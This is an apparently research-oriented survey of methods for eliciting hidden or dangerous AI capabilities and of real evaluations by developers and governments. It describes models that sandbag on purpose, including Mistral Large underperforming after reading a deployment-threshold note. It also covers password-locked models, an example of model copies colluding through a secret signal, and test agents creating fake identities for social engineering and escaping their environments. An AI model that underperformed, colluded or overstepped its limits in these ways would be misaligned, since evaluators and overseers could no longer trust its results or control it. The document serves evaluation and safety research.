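| Phi-3-medium | Instruction in the prompt | School science, multiple choice | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Password lock | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 3.12 | 1.01 |
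| DeepSeek Math, 7 billion | Password lock | School arithmetic | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large | A note it read during the task | School arithmetic | 1.52 | 1.08 |

The ratio was higher for the underperforming model in all 17 combinations of model and test that used an instruction. A simple classifier given only the ratio identified underperformance in unfamiliar models with about 96 per cent accuracy.

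The largest ratios are less impressive than they look. Since no score can exceed 100 per cent, a ratio above 10 means Phi-3-medium started below 10 per cent. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25 per cent, so the model must have been avoiding the right answers. Noise that merely scrambled its choices would raise its score from 10 to 25 per cent, a ratio of 2.5, without revealing any knowledge.

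Mistral Large is the most interesting case because nobody told it to do badly. It was instructed to do its best, but then read in a developer's note that the company would not deploy it if it did too well in mathematics. It solved 20 of 30 problems, and its written reasoning cited the note's threshold to explain some of the wrong answers. Two of the noisy copies solved all 30 and did not mention the note's incentives.

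Choosing the best of 500 copies would raise the score even if the noise did nothing useful. If each copy had an independent two-in-three chance of solving each problem, the best copy would typically solve about 27 of the 30, or 1.35 times the average copy's 20, but only about one search in 400 would produce a perfect score. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for two perfect copies, though it could account for a smaller gain.

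The method needs an answer key, because without one an evaluator with 500 sets of answers can't tell which copy of the model did best. Tice and colleagues recommend the method where good demonstrations are lacking. That description fits tasks that people can mark but not perform, and tasks whose demonstrations would be too hazardous to write.

### Where noise stopped working

Later results were weaker. In experiments after the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that adding noise to a model's internals did not work reliably on models trained to underperform. They also found that it could not distinguish trained underperformance from ordinary under-elicitation.

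Long answers are a further difficulty, because noise damages the ability as well as the lock that hides it. If noise causes an error in 1 per cent of steps, a model that answers with a single letter is right 99 per cent of the time, but a model that must get 200 steps right in a row succeeds only about 13 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Tice and colleagues say the effect may be weaker on harder benchmarks, and they leave tests on software engineering to future work.

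*Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* reports experiments that add noise to a model's activations instead of its weights. In one, a prompt told a Qwen model to answer sums like a toddler who can't count. Noise helped a lot when the model had to answer at once, but only moderately when it could reason first. Another experiment tested the password-locked mathematics model of Greenblatt and colleagues on 32 competition problems. Noise brought no gain when the model always chose its most likely next word, and even the best of 100 noise patterns brought only a small gain when it sampled words according to their probabilities.

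A small gain could still matter if it supplied the first success that reinforcement learning needs. One example in the essay is a secret signal that two copies of a model might use to collude. People can easily check whether a proposed signal works, but a model hiding it will never propose it in training. Noise that produced the right signal once in 10,000 attempts would be far better than guessing. But in the essay's own trial on the locked model, adding noise to the attempts never really helped the training. The essay calls the results so far "lukewarm", especially for complex behaviour that takes many words.

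### Steering a model with a trained model's timing

Noise is blind, whereas steering needs a direction. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, took their directions from "thinking" models, which developers have trained to reason at length before answering. They wanted to know whether this training gives a base model new skills or only teaches it when to use the ones it has. Their method has three steps:

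1. A small sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences of the thinking model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 kinds, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking.
2. For each kind, the researchers train a steering vector, a set of numbers to add to the base model's activations. They adjust it until the base model is more likely to write the thinking model's next word at points where the two models disagree.
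3. The base model then solves new problems while the thinking model reads along. Wherever the two disagree about the next word, the thinking model's activations determine which vector to add.

The researchers tested nine pairs of models on mathematics, each pair made up of a base model and a thinking model, and measured how much of the gap between the two steering closed. Steering closed about 76 per cent of the gap on average for the four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about a tenth for the four trained by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

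| Thinking model | Test | Base model | Steered base model | Thinking model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 7 billion parameters | School arithmetic | 71.5% | 90.7% | 93.4% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 billion | Competition mathematics | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, 32 billion | School arithmetic | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning, 32 billion | Competition mathematics | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
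| Distillation, 32 billion | School arithmetic | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Distillation, 32 billion | Competition mathematics | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it could already perform. Distillation may instead teach the model new steps, although they acknowledge that their vectors may have captured those steps badly. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed only about half of the gap on the harder problems, so the average of 76 per cent somewhat overstates the method's performance.

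With these models, steering affected only about 5 to 12 per cent of the words, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. The researchers argue that so few interventions can't carry enough information to dictate an answer. But a choice among 15 vectors can carry almost 4 bits, so forty such choices in one solution could carry more than 150 bits, while specifying a numerical answer takes perhaps 10 or 20. The experiment therefore doesn't fully rule out that the thinking model sometimes steered the base model towards a particular answer.

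The larger problem for an evaluator without data is how much the method depends on outside information. The researchers trained the vectors on the thinking model's text, used its predictions and activations to control every intervention, and used correct answers to choose the best of three sets of vectors. The thinking model itself could be trained only because someone could already score attempts or supply good reasoning to imitate. The results are strong evidence that base models have abilities that their ordinary outputs don't reveal, but getting that evidence required a fully trained model for comparison. Zhang and colleagues' word substitutions, which recovered most of a similar gap, also depended on a fully trained model.

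An evaluator might be able to train a thinking model on mathematics, then use the timing of its reasoning steps to steer a base model on a task that nobody can grade. However, Venhoff and colleagues tested only mathematics and report that their categories of reasoning are skewed towards it.

### Searching for behaviour that nobody has named

All the methods so far require an evaluator to know which task to test. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, look for behaviour without specifying it in advance. They add a vector θ to the activations at an early layer of the model and search for the vector that most changes the activations at a later layer. In a simple form, the search maximises

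Σ ‖aₜ(θ) − aₜ(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R,

where aₜ(θ) stands for the later activations at token t when the vector is present, aₜ(0) for the same activations without it, and R for the vector's fixed length. Most random pushes fade as they pass through the network. A push that grows instead probably lies along a direction that the network uses for something.

The search starts from a random vector and improves it step by step. Different starting points can lead to different vectors, and Mack and Turner often required each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones. If the length R is too small, the vector has no effect, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. They usually found a range in between that produced varied but fluent text. With random vectors of the same length, the model mostly just rephrased what it would have written without them.

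Their clearest success was with a small Qwen model and problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" The prompt included an example that gave only the answer, so the model answered immediately and was right 11 per cent of the time. The researchers trained 32 vectors on a single such prompt, without using its answer. Seven made the model work through the problem in steps, and one of these raised its accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63 per cent. An evaluator who had never heard of step-by-step prompting could have discovered it this way.

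The researchers also tested the method on behaviour they had planted. They trained models to do arithmetic normally, but to declare a love of cheese or repeat an insult when certain numbers came up. Of the 100 vectors they trained on an ordinary problem, a few brought out each response. But the method missed a subtler change, in which a particular pair of numbers made the model swap addition and multiplication inside otherwise normal working. The search tends to find changes that alter a lot at once, such as a new subject or tone. A dangerous skill might differ from ordinary behaviour only in small details, like the swapped operations.

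### Why a large change need not be a skill

One of Mack and Turner's vectors made a larger Qwen model treat ambiguous questions as questions about the video game Minecraft. The change was large and consistent, but it damaged the model's knowledge of the game. The steered model's answer to how to tame a wolf was raw fish. The correct answer is bones, which the unsteered model gave when asked about Minecraft directly. Another alteration, to some of the weights, made a model explain its arithmetic in Portuguese. When asked to multiply 10 by 10, the altered model added 8 and 9 instead and answered 17.

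The search rewards these changes as readily as step-by-step reasoning, because it measures only how far the activations move. Mack and Turner could pick out the useful vector because they knew the answers to the sums. On a task that nobody can grade, an evaluator would have no way to choose among the vectors.

It is also unclear whether the model already had the behaviour. Commenters on Mack and Turner's essay point out that an added vector can push a network into a state that no real input would produce. The result then shows what the network can do with the vector added, which may differ from what it does without it. One commenter notes that an optimised input can make even an untrained network output a chosen fact. That commenter is more hopeful about Mack and Turner's search because it doesn't aim at a particular output and did find behaviour that the researchers knew was there. Another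 suggests looking for an ordinary prompt that has the same effect as the vector. If a reasonable prompt does, the behaviour is a hidden capability as Greenblatt and colleagues define it.

Mack's follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, finds many vectors at once by approximating the network between the two layers with a much simpler one. In a seven-billion-parameter model, it can find 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on a single processor. On a password-locked mathematics model, the best vector raised accuracy from 3 to 23 per cent, which Mack counts as 32 per cent of the locked performance. Random noise achieved less on similar material, but an evaluator who took 23 per cent as the model's limit would badly underestimate it. Identifying the best vector also required marking the answers.

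### Letting one model set tests for another

Researchers can also look for unknown abilities without altering or searching a model's internals, by testing it on a very large number of tasks. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) use a language model, called the scientist, to invent the tasks. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new kind, with instructions and a scoring method. The system discards the proposal if it is too similar to its nearest neighbours in the archive. Otherwise the model being tested, called the subject, attempts the task several times, and the system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness. The scientist and the subject can be the same model.

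With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in both roles, 5,000 proposals yielded 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each, ranging from legal interpretation to puzzles. GPT-4o solved a new version of a well-known logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. About a fifth of its proposals were still new at the end, so the search was not exhausted. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it produced 2,873 new tasks, many of them more unusual. The number and kind of abilities found therefore depend on which tasks the scientist model can propose, and the total can't be used to estimate how many remain.

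Human reviewers judged 92.2 per cent of a sample of the tasks clear and valid. A program marked the tasks that had one correct answer, and a language model marked the rest. The automatic marks mostly agreed with human marks but were slightly too generous, and agreement fell on the tasks that people rated "very difficult". Even human marks would be doubtful for the abilities of most concern here.

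The method needs a scorer but no dataset from the evaluator, and it brings out abilities only by asking the subject to reason step by step. A sandbagging model would fail, and the archive would list the failure as a weakness. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) also has one model write tests for another, but it starts from questions with known answers and keeps the new questions that the tested model gets wrong. This maps a model's weaknesses well but reveals little about strengths the model doesn't show.

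### Asking another model what the activations mean

A vector or a list of active features means little to most people. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) therefore train a language model, the decoder, to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. An evaluator could ask what instructions the other model has received, and the decoder would answer from the activations alone. The researchers used the decoder to recover hidden instructions and extract facts about how things are related.

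The decoder learns from activations paired with questions and correct answers, so it needs labels, though they can come from harmless material. Using it on a dangerous ability would then be another case of training on a substitute. If the training questions cover only things that people know, the decoder could become a human simulator, like the reporter in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The decoder is also a language model with its own knowledge, so when it gives a correct chemical fact, an evaluator has to check that the fact came from the activations and not from the decoder's memory.

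### Chess knowledge beyond the grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero chess knowledge that people lacked, then tested it on experts. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any human player.

To choose a move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along continuations it rejected, and looked for a direction v that separates the two:

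v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻,

where z⁺ stands for activations from a preferred line and z⁻ for activations from a rejected one. Among the directions that satisfied this, they sought one that used few of the activations, since a simple direction is more likely to correspond to a single idea. No person had to name the idea or label any positions.

They then filtered the results for concepts that were both teachable and new. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether that version chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. They tested whether it was new by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept's direction better than patterns from human games.

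In the final test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles built from the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The test had few players and no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle.

People who could not have demonstrated a skill learned something of it from a model's internals, which is encouraging for work on dangerous capabilities. If evaluators could do the same, they might be able to judge attempts that they couldn't judge before. But every stage of this work relied on the rules of chess, which determine who has won. Because of them, AlphaZero could learn from the results of millions of games, and the researchers could be sure that the later version was stronger than the earlier one. AlphaZero's moves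 could then serve as the answer key for the puzzles, even where no grandmaster would have found them.

Unlike a game, a ten-year political plan has no win that would show whether a model was right to prefer it. The same method could still find a direction that separates the plans a model prefers from those it rejects, and a weaker model might even be taught that direction.

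## How developers and governments have tested such abilities

Governments and companies testing real models for dangerous abilities often lack a standard as decisive as the rules of chess for scoring the results. The methods they use instead depend mostly on why the training data is missing.

### Nuclear tests in a secure environment

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, is a public example of testing with classified knowledge. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to get harmful help from a model. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before. The testers later tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

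The arrangement lets people who already know the restricted facts test the model. They can recognise a correct answer, and nobody has to write a dataset that an uncleared person might read. Very little information comes back to the developer. After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from an innocent one about energy, medicine or policy, written at a classification level that allowed NNSA to share it.

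Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that looks for misuse of Claude. Anthropic and NNSA had to test it without exchanging nuclear secrets or customers' conversations, so Anthropic generated test prompts and NNSA confirmed whether the classifier had sorted them correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. Those figures imply that only about 80 of every 300 prompts were harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 per cent could still raise none in 80 attempts, and in real use this one wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

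The same exchange, in which the company writes the questions and NNSA marks them, would be harder to use for elicitation. NNSA reveals little by confirming that a conversation is about weapons, but confirming that a weapon design is correct would disclose information it has to protect. It therefore couldn't send a company such verdicts to use as a reward signal, and would have to train the model itself inside the secure environment. The trained weights might then contain restricted information and have to stay there, though NNSA could perhaps release a test score.

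Anthropic's account of the project describes red-teaming but doesn't mention fine-tuning on classified material. It gives the classifier's accuracy but no results on what Claude could do. Firstpost reported during the pilot that Anthropic had disclosed no findings because of the nature of the work. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the test results were reassuring or how hard the testers tried.

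More is public about one evaluation of frontier models' cyber abilities by the British government's AI Security Institute, because something went wrong. Without the institute's approval, agents created fake human identities and used them for social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) counts this among three major incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. The incident is evidence that agents will attempt impersonation when nobody has trained or asked them to, but one incident is weak evidence of how often it would work.

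### Questions that are safe to publish

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry is unclassified but hazardous to compile, so evaluators write questions about related skills instead. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind that OpenAI built for a study of its open-weight model gpt-oss.

Scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not available online. They invented three faults for each procedure. For each fault, they described a step that someone might get wrong and the result of the experiment, and the model had to explain the problem. OpenAI kept 52 of more than 100 procedures, and twelve experts answered one question on each procedure to provide a human baseline. The questions test practical knowledge that textbooks tend to leave out.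 The procedures are harmless, but an attacker with little experience would need the same kind of knowledge.

It is unclear how well a safe test predicts dangerous performance. Jin and colleagues compared twelve commercial models on chemical and biological knowledge, resistance to pressure, and how usable their harmful answers were when they complied. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, where 1 would mean that two measures ranked the models identically. A model's score on a multiple-choice test is therefore only a rough guide to how much practical help it would give.

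An outside tester can also mistake a company's filter for a model's limits. Jin and colleagues found services that silently dropped up to 78.6 per cent of requests before returning any answer. An evaluator who counted the dropped requests as wrong answers would underestimate the model, and someone who stole its weights would not face the filter.

AI graders can also be inaccurate. Jin and colleagues' AI judge scored the usability of harmful answers about 18 points higher on a 100-point scale than three human experts did. Its ranking of the answers matched the experts' moderately well, so the researchers use it only to rank models. An evaluator who compared such a score with a fixed danger threshold could reach the wrong conclusion even if the model had performed to its full ability.

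### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

Before publicly releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what a skilled attacker could make the model do. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker could collect specialised data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

The developers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's scores on general tests held up. Refusals can hide much of what a model can do. On one test that required long answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fully retrained model scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20 per cent.

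Removing refusals brings out an ability that a model openly declines to use. In the auditing game, the same approach didn't bring out the abilities of models that had learned to imitate a weaker one. OpenAI's study examined misuse by people, so it doesn't show what would happen with a sandbagging model.

The researchers then trained gpt-oss to do better at biology. They combined public question sets with OpenAI's own data and taught the model to search the web as it worked. They had too few examples for training its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into procedures from the internet for gpt-oss to find. Producing labels this way takes little work because the location of each inserted error is already known. But the exercise covers only the kinds of mistake that o3 inserted, and gpt-oss was still worse than experts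 at finding errors after this training.

| Biology test | What the model had to do | Human expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Choose answers about practical know-how | 80% | One point better |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Worse |
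| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why an experiment failed | Set by twelve experts | Worse |

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. If a model trained to be as dangerous as possible still does worse than o3, it should also be below that level. This argument depends on the tests measuring what a novice would need and on the judgement about o3 being right.

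OpenAI had the nonprofit SecureBio run four further tests, on which the retrained model performed about as well as o3 on average. Letting several copies of the model vote on each answer did not improve its results.

Training achieved much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, most of them written for school and university students, then tested it on professional ones. The score rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. They also had the model imitate successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and tried several ways of choosing the best of many attempts. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

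This null result is more informative than most because Wallace and colleagues examined why the model failed. The model never refused, so there were no refusals to remove. In 74 per cent of attempts it didn't use the web at all, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too soon. More computer security data would probably not have corrected these weaknesses.

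The result is weaker evidence about the ability to find previously unknown software flaws, called zero-days. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data contained no real examples of zero-days, and they list simple scaffolds and small datasets among other reasons they might have under-elicited the model. Their hardest tests were simulated networks, in which an attacker has to chain many steps together. Every model scored zero on these without hints, so those scores can't show whether training brought any model closer to success.

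Repeated attempts would also have raised the model's score. The researchers estimated from its results with a few attempts that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. How dangerous such an ability is depends on where it is used. Someone searching public code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but someone attacking a live system would risk discovery.

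Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published thirteen months later, reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the higher "Critical" level. According to OpenAI, a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. People can't demonstrate how to exploit a flaw they don't know about, but they can check whether a model's attack works if they have a copy of the system. A developer can therefore confirm that a model has this ability by verifying its successful attacks, even without examples to train on.

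A model may acquire such an ability without dangerous training data. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the tests it ran before release, Anthropic writes that it didn't specifically train the model for cyber tasks and attributes any skill in them to general improvement. This makes it more plausible that practice on harmless programming could bring out cyber abilities. It also means that a developer can't conclude that a model lacks an ability just because its training didn't include tasks that require it.

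### What the European code requires

OpenAI based its study on what an attacker could manage, which is also the standard for elicitation in the European Union's Code of Practice. The Code also requires signatories to give the model tools and scaffolds like those it would have in use. It calls for state-of-the-art techniques, which should also reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. Possible methods listed in the Code include fine-tuning, prompt engineering and extra computing at test time.

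The standard makes hazardous data somewhat easier to deal with. A company worried about a small criminal group needs only training material as good as that group could assemble, not a perfect manual. But a foreign weapons programme may have classified data that the company can't obtain. And if the concern is that a model might act against its operators' wishes, no human attacker's skill could set the standard.

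Requiring state-of-the-art elicitation methods has a similar weakness. Even the best available method may have a low detection rate for some abilities, so a company could meet the requirement, find no dangerous ability, and still have little evidence that the model lacks one.

### People with and without the model

Human-uplift trials test whether a model helps people do something harmful. Organisers typically divide people without specialist training into two groups at random. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model. Each participant then plans or carries out a task related to the danger, and experts mark the result. The uplift is the difference between the groups' average scores.

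Such a trial requires people who can mark the work, but nobody has to write demonstrations for the model. The answers can still be hazardous, so the organisers must guard them. Small trials can also miss real effects. Suppose each group has ten people and individual scores typically vary by 20 points around the average. Chance alone could then easily produce a difference of up to about 19 points between the groups, so a real uplift of 15 points could go undetected.

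The trial's results also depend on how well the participants can elicit the model's abilities. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, so the group with the model may gain little from an ability that an expert would have drawn out. This is realistic if the danger comes from novices, but it makes the trial a poor measure of the model's full abilities.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", and gave them as a reason for the strong biological safeguards on its models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the statement.

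Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. Testing for CB-2 faces several of the obstacles to getting data. There are no existing examples of a weapon that hasn't been invented, writing a design for one would be hazardous, and nobody can responsibly build it to see whether the design works.

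In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it judged that Claude Opus 5 was no more dangerous in this respect than Mythos 5. Comparing a new model with an older one saves effort, as it did with gpt-oss and o3, but any uncertainty in the older model's assessment carries over to the new one. In September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2.

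The evidence for these judgements came from tests with people and automated tests. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the September decision, reports that the newest automated test for CB-2 it knew of dated from May. In that test, a model designs sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. The task is a substitute for work on a new weapon, to which skill at designing RNA could contribute. The test doesn't show whether a high-scoring model could manage the rest of that work, or whether a low-scoring one could contribute in some other way.

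Since February 2026, Anthropic has put less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on its overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An overall assessment can take safeguards into account when tests of ability are inconclusive, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which test result would have changed the decision.

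### Results that nobody could demonstrate in advance

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved problems whose solutions no human could have shown them. These results show what developers can elicit from a model when nobody can demonstrate a solution but answers can be reliably checked. The problems were not tests of dangerous capabilities, though one had possible consequences for security.

On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered million-dollar prizes in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and OpenAI proved that their solutions can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that a computer checked it (*Why would you ruin your career?*,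 2026).

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it can score attempts that no mathematician could have written. As with a safe whose combination is lost, evaluators can recognize a solution even though no one can supply one beforehand. But checking attempts doesn't make success more frequent. If all the agents worked throughout, they spent 880,000 agent-hours on the problem, or about a century for a single agent. An evaluator who had let one agent try for a day would probably have reported that the model couldn't solve the problem.

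The published figures don't separate the effect of training from the effect of running so many agents. The extent of the human contribution is also disputed. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's earlier prompts to its coding tool couldn't have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents' success came partly from a human idea and is weaker evidence that models can find such methods by themselves.

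It is also hard to draw general lessons from such successes, because companies announce the problems their systems solve and seldom list those on which a similar effort failed. Ten announced proofs could come from ten attempts or from a thousand. Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate the chance that the same procedure would bring out another ability the model has.

At the end of November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results that an internal Claude model found. Lattice cryptography hides information using math problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and is meant to withstand quantum computers. The Record, in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The results were verified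 in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Lean can confirm a theorem about an attack, but not whether the attack endangers anyone. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n, but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. One such function is n^(log₂ n), which equals 2¹⁰⁰ at n = 1,024. That is tiny compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ but still far too many steps for any computer. An algorithm can therefore be a large theoretical advance without posing an immediate danger.

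A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the attack's practical impact. It found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main US standards built on lattices. The group expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to keep adopting cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, also said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it remained confident in its standards.

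The panel could do this because its members understood the systems under threat, even though they hadn't found the attack themselves. If a model produced a design in a field where nobody could follow how the result connects to its use, evaluators might learn very little about the danger from a correct proof. They would also need to assess future improvements, which a proof checker can't do.

### Why persuasion and planning are harder to check

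Proofs and computer attacks are unusually easy to test because a computer can check an attempt quickly, looking convincing doesn't help a wrong answer pass, and evaluators can run the check without harming anyone. A plan to change a country's politics lacks all three properties.

Evaluators can measure small acts of persuasion. They might ask volunteers for their opinions, let them talk to a model, and ask again an hour later. A control group that discussed another topic would show how much opinions drift anyway. But changing a few answers in a laboratory is only a substitute for changing a population's opinions over years, while opponents reply, newspapers investigate and events intervene. The model's best strategy might depend on those reactions.

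Even an evaluator who carried out the real plan couldn't observe what would have happened without it, and so couldn't measure its effect. The delay alone rules out ordinary reinforcement learning, because a ten-year plan would provide one score per decade, whereas the experiments on locked models used 32,000 scored attempts.

An evaluator could get faster answers by simulating a society and observing how its inhabitants respond to a model's plan. But the simulation's designers have to decide how those inhabitants change their minds, and training would then reward plans that suit the simulation. If the designers misunderstand politics, a plan that would work in the real world could score badly.

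### What outside reviewers could check

When no test can settle whether a model has a dangerous ability, developers make a broader argument about risk, and outside experts may review it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some from AI research. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. Based on the overall trend and some information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably couldn't automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

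Three months later, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access, with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. METR could ask for evidence it had no time to produce itself, but it depended on Anthropic's account of how hard the company had tried to bring out the model's abilities.

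In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. They used only Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

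An argument that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited depends heavily on elicitation. If tests have missed an important ability, the argument's main premise is false. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 (2025) said that the company lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the relevant abilities.

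METR had much better access for two reports in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models available on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw extensive internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were redacted. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain how to combine it.
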